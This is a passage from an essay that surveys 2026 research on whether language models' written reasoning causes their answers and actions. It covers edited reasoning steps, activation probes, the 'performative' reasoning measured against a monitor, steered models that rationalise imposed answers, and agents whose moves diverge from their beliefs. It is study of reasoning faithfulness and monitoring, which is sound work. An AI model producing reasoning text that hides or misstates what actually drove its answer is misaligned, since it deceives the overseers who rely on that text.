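Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked at how this influence varies with difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. For example, they might change a 2 to a 7 in a sum. The table gives the percentage of continuations that ended in a wrong answer.

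| Model | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Harder reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

The first two models were more likely to be misled on the tasks they found harder. But the researchers had altered numbers in the arithmetic questions and verbal claims in the others, so the kind of alteration might have explained the pattern. To check, they altered numbers in a hard arithmetic task. Gemma's rate of wrong answers there was 64.5%, about 16 times its rate in school arithmetic. When they inserted false verbal claims into the school arithmetic, the rate was 6.5%. Difficulty therefore mattered much more than the kind of alteration.

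The usual pattern was weaker in the third model, which had learned to reason from a much larger one. Jia and Mu attribute this to the model's habit of checking its own work, although they had also filtered its answers differently. The table's figures for the hardest tasks are probably too high. Human readers who checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations put the rate for those tasks at 24%, still above the 15% they found for general knowledge.

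These results show when a written step constrains what follows, but a good reasoner should resist a false step. If someone altered Marta's notes to say that the drive to the airport takes nine minutes, she should ignore them, and she would still be acting on the true driving time. A model that recovers from an altered step may have ignored its reasoning or corrected it without saying so. The researchers could not reliably distinguish the two. The model they used to judge the recoveries classed between 4% and 89% of them as silent, depending on how they worded its instructions.

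A model can get even an easy problem wrong if it is given enough faulty reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used ten problems that two versions of a model solved correctly without reasoning. Replaying faulty reasoning from one version reproduced that version's wrong answer on all ten. Perhaps a model has less chance to recover from a longer faulty text than from a single altered step.

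Text can also control physical actions. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), researchers replaced only the reasoning of a model that steers through its surroundings, and its decisions changed. The model might have been copying phrases such as "turn right" from the new text, which would be a deviant cause like the word "evening". The researchers therefore also tried plausible but wrong reasoning, which disrupted the decisions about as badly. They take this as evidence that the model followed the conclusion rather than just matching words.

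Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, set a stricter standard for self-driving cars. If an experimenter overwrites "keep to this lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the camera image must have no other route that could restore the original decision. They prove that a policy that meets this standard will always give reasons that are consistent with the scene, with each other and with the action. The reverse does not hold, because a policy can produce consistent reasons without using them to choose its action.

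Davidson's account allows reasons to produce an action without passing through the written reasons. A driver who swerves around a fallen tree does so because of the tree, even if she thinks no words about it. The same paper describes a test closer to what Davidson's account requires, in which the experimenters edit the obstacle out of the camera image. If the car changed lanes because of the obstacle, it should now go straight. Training a planner to give more faithful reasons made it 1.6 times as responsive to rare scenes of this kind as a leading system.

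### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

Reading a model's activations doesn't change the model, so on its own it is weaker causal evidence than deleting a reasoning step. But it can reveal a decision that doesn't appear in the text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in the reasoning, they used a probe to predict the model's final answer from its activations, forced the model to answer immediately, and asked a separate model, the monitor, whether the model had committed to an answer in the text so far.

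On fairly easy questions of general knowledge, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor caught up only later. On graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together, at least for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers measured the difference with a performativity rate:

performativity = |rise in the probe's accuracy per step − rise in the monitor's accuracy per step|, averaged over the reasoning

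This was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. Stopping the models once the probe's confidence was high cut up to 80% of the text on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy.

"Theater" is a fair description of text that presents a settled question as open, but such text may still have a purpose. Checking a sum usually confirms the original answer, but the check matters if it uncovers a mistake. Boppana and colleagues found some signs of genuine reconsideration. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in answers where the probe also detected a large shift in the model's belief, though the two did not reliably happen at the same moment.

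Cox and colleagues looked for answers even earlier, at the last piece of text before the reasoning began. They measured how likely their probes were to score a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, which is 0.5 for guessing. On three of the four tasks, this probability was almost always above 0.9, and often above 0.99. On the fourth, logical deduction, it was between 0.69 and 0.88. Written reasoning improved the models' accuracy most on that task, so the models seem to have worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

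Some decisions form during the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a system that decides whether to step in or stay silent. Before the system reasoned, its activations predicted the decision with a score of 0.664 on the same scale, barely better than the 0.631 from the input text alone. The decision became easy to predict from the activations only near the end of the reasoning. Other versions of the system gave their decision before explaining it, so the explanation could not have produced the decision.

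### Changing the activations

To find out whether an early answer influences the later one, researchers have to change the early answer. Cox and colleagues did this with a method much like the one Maar and colleagues had used to steer rhymes. They shifted their models' activations along the difference between the average activations before "yes" answers and those before "no" answers. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than an equally large shift in an unrelated direction.

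The models' explanations changed too. One model had correctly judged that a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi shooting a free throw was implausible. When the researchers altered its activations to push it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. This clearly fails Davidson's causal condition, because the premise supports the answer, but the researchers know that the answer changed because they altered the activations. In other cases, a model stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow.

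The experimenters kept altering the activations while the model wrote its final answer, so the changes may have partly affected the answer directly rather than through an earlier decision. The same method had little success on a model trained to reason at length. The experiment therefore shows that small models can rationalise an answer imposed on them, but it doesn't show how often current models rationalise their answers without such intervention.

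Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, come closest to testing whether an action changes to fit a changed reason. They asked models questions that required combining invented facts. Suppose the teacher of Blick is Dorv, the neighbour of Dorv is Tamp and the neighbour of Kest is Lorn. When asked for the neighbour of Blick's teacher, a model writes "Dorv" as its first step and "Tamp" as its answer. The researchers then replace the activations at "Dorv" with activations from a run in which that step was "Kest". If the model is using the step, its answer should change to "Lorn", and any other change counts as a failure.

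Qwen3-4B's answer changed to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases, compared with about 11% when the researchers put the same activations in a random place. Changing the original fact in the question succeeded only 83% of the time, so the written steps carried nearly all the influence that the method could detect. Editing the word in the text succeeded more often, in 88.2% of cases, perhaps because a model can reread edited text and adjust to it. A smaller model's success rate fell from 68% on two-step chains to 30% on six-step chains.

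This experiment satisfies more of the conditions than the others, because a specific change in a stated step changes the answer in the way it should. But in this task the model can reach the answer only by following the chain, and it has no competing considerations to weigh. The link is less clear in ordinary reasoning. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports that how well a small model's reasoning matched the concepts active inside it had almost no correlation with how much the reasoning affected the answer (0.04 on one set of questions and 0.12 on another). So a text can accurately reflect what is going on in a model without producing the answer.

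### The gap between belief and action

These studies all examine what produces an answer. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an agent's moves make sense given its own beliefs and values. It uses GPT-OSS-20B, the model that Arghal and colleagues studied, and a similar grid with a key and a locked door. The model made 3,194 decisions in 200 runs.

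The researchers estimated the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door with probes. They estimated its values from its choices, assuming that it was more likely to make moves that led to situations it valued more. The belief-action gap is then

R = average value of the best move − average value of the move the model made

where each average covers all the situations the model might be in, weighted by its estimated credence in each. Suppose it has a credence of 0.7 that it is in a corridor and 0.3 that it is beside a door. Moving right is worth 2 in the corridor and 0 beside the door, while moving up is worth 1 in both. On average, moving right is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4 and moving up is worth 1. If the model moves up, the gap is 0.4, even if it turns out to have been beside the door.

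The average gap between the model's moves and what its beliefs supported was 0.467 when the researchers made it move at once and 0.268 after it reasoned. Its beliefs had not become clearer, since the probes identified its exact position in 34.8% of new situations before the reasoning and 13.1% afterward. Reasoning therefore seems to have brought the moves closer to what the beliefs supported without improving the beliefs.

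The weak point is the estimate of the model's values. In situations it had not been fitted to, it correctly predicted 29.2% of the moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterward, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. If the estimate barely predicts what the model does, a large gap may reflect a poor estimate more than the model's behavior. The researchers also fitted separate values before and after the reasoning. Since these values come from the same kind of choices used to measure the gap, a better fit could by itself make the gap smaller. The direction of the result held when they varied one of the settings, but this does not remove the problem.

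Three individual cases don't depend on the estimated values. In each, the model walked into a wall, although when the researchers asked, it correctly said that the way was blocked. It might have worked this out only in response to the question, so even these cases don't prove that it ignored a belief it held when it moved.

In a further 1,276 decisions, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose. Its preferred move typically settled 49% of the way through the text. In the 753 cases where the text clearly committed to a move, the preference had almost always settled before that commitment, typically 523 tokens earlier. The preference had changed six times on average before settling.

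"Settled" here means only that the preference did not change again, which an observer can know only afterwards. Even when the model gave a move more than a 90% chance, it later changed its preference at least once in 8.9% of cases. An intention in Bratman's sense requires more than a lasting preference, because the agent must also treat the question as closed. The second half of the text also contained more problem-solving than the first, so the model was not just repeating a conclusion.

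The text nevertheless strongly affected the moves. When Okcu and colleagues paired the description of one grid with reasoning about another situation, the model gave the move that fitted the borrowed reasoning a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67, and its original move only 0.13 to 0.17. Adding a sentence saying that the model's second-favourite move was correct always changed its preference when it was less than 70% sure of its move, and 62.5% of the time when it was at least 95% sure. Most edits to the model's activations had little effect, although the researchers stress that they tried only certain kinds.

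These results support the view that reasoning text helps to cause actions, but they raise doubt about whether it does so in the right way. A bare assertion that a move is correct gives no reason for the move, and reasoning about a different situation gives a bad reason. An agent that follows both responds much more to the text's content than to whether that content is true of its current grid.

### Deciding first and explaining afterwards

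A model that settles on its answer before it writes any reasons may still have acted for a reason. A driver may brake and only afterwards say that she did it because she saw a child. That was still her reason if seeing the child made her brake.

A similar argument once arose about people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some writers took Benjamin Libet's experiments on brain activity to suggest that intentions do not cause actions, but most philosophers now think this conclusion rests on faulty grounds. An early signal that predicts a choice, whether in a brain or a model's activations, may be part of how the agent responds to reasons.

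People also give reasons that were not theirs, which psychologists call confabulation. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. They cited the quality of the stockings, and nearly all denied that position had influenced them when the experimenters asked. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive and then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most failed to notice, and many explained a choice they had not made. Lindsey's test with the word "bread" has a similar design.

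These people can still act for reasons. The shopper had a reason to name a pair, because someone had asked her to, but the quality of that pair was not her reason for preferring it to the others. A model that confabulates may also be acting for some reason. But the comparison with people doesn't make any particular explanation from a model more believable. The experimenters also deliberately chose situations in which people were likely to be wrong about themselves, so their results don't show how often people misreport why they took a train or cancelled a dinner.

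Steered models challenge von Wright's view that the reason for an action is the one that best fits the agent's understanding of itself. A steered model that writes that Messi plays basketball gives an account that fits its answer very well but is wrong about why it gave that answer. An account that has to fit a person's whole life history is harder to fake. A model in a single session has hardly any history to fit, so looking for causes matters more.

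### Whether moral evaluations test for reasons

A model whose explanations are accurate may still respond to the wrong things. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, AAAI 2026) examined 69 studies of the moral competence of language models. All but one evaluated the models' verdicts, and 33 also asked for justifications. None investigated whether the verdicts were based on those justifications.

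Snoswell and colleagues think matching human verdicts is usually the wrong goal, because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. They instead expect a model to avoid clearly unreasonable verdicts, justify its verdicts adequately, treat similar cases alike and make only reasonable mistakes. They also hold that a justification is valuable only if the agent would treat the same consideration as equally binding in similar cases.

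That last condition could be used to test responsiveness to reasons. If the travel software refuses to wake a driver at four in the morning because he has just worked a night shift, it should also hesitate to send an exhausted guide to meet the professor. If it doesn't, tiredness was probably not its reason, or not one that it weighs consistently. The paper does not provide such a test, but it calls for combining work on moral reasoning with experiments on faithfulness.

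It also identifies a weakness in most of the faithfulness experiments. Nearly all the moral studies present a short story in which the relevant facts already stand out, much as a planted hint does, whereas an agent at work has to notice them for itself. A better test would mention the driver's night shift once among a hundred ordinary messages and check whether the software changes the pickup time. Two other versions would give the driver a day off instead or change only the colour of his car. Software that responded to the night shift should move the pickup only in the first version. Even then, it might have reacted to the words "night shift" rather than to the driver's tiredness, so the experimenters would also need a version in which another driver had worked the shift.
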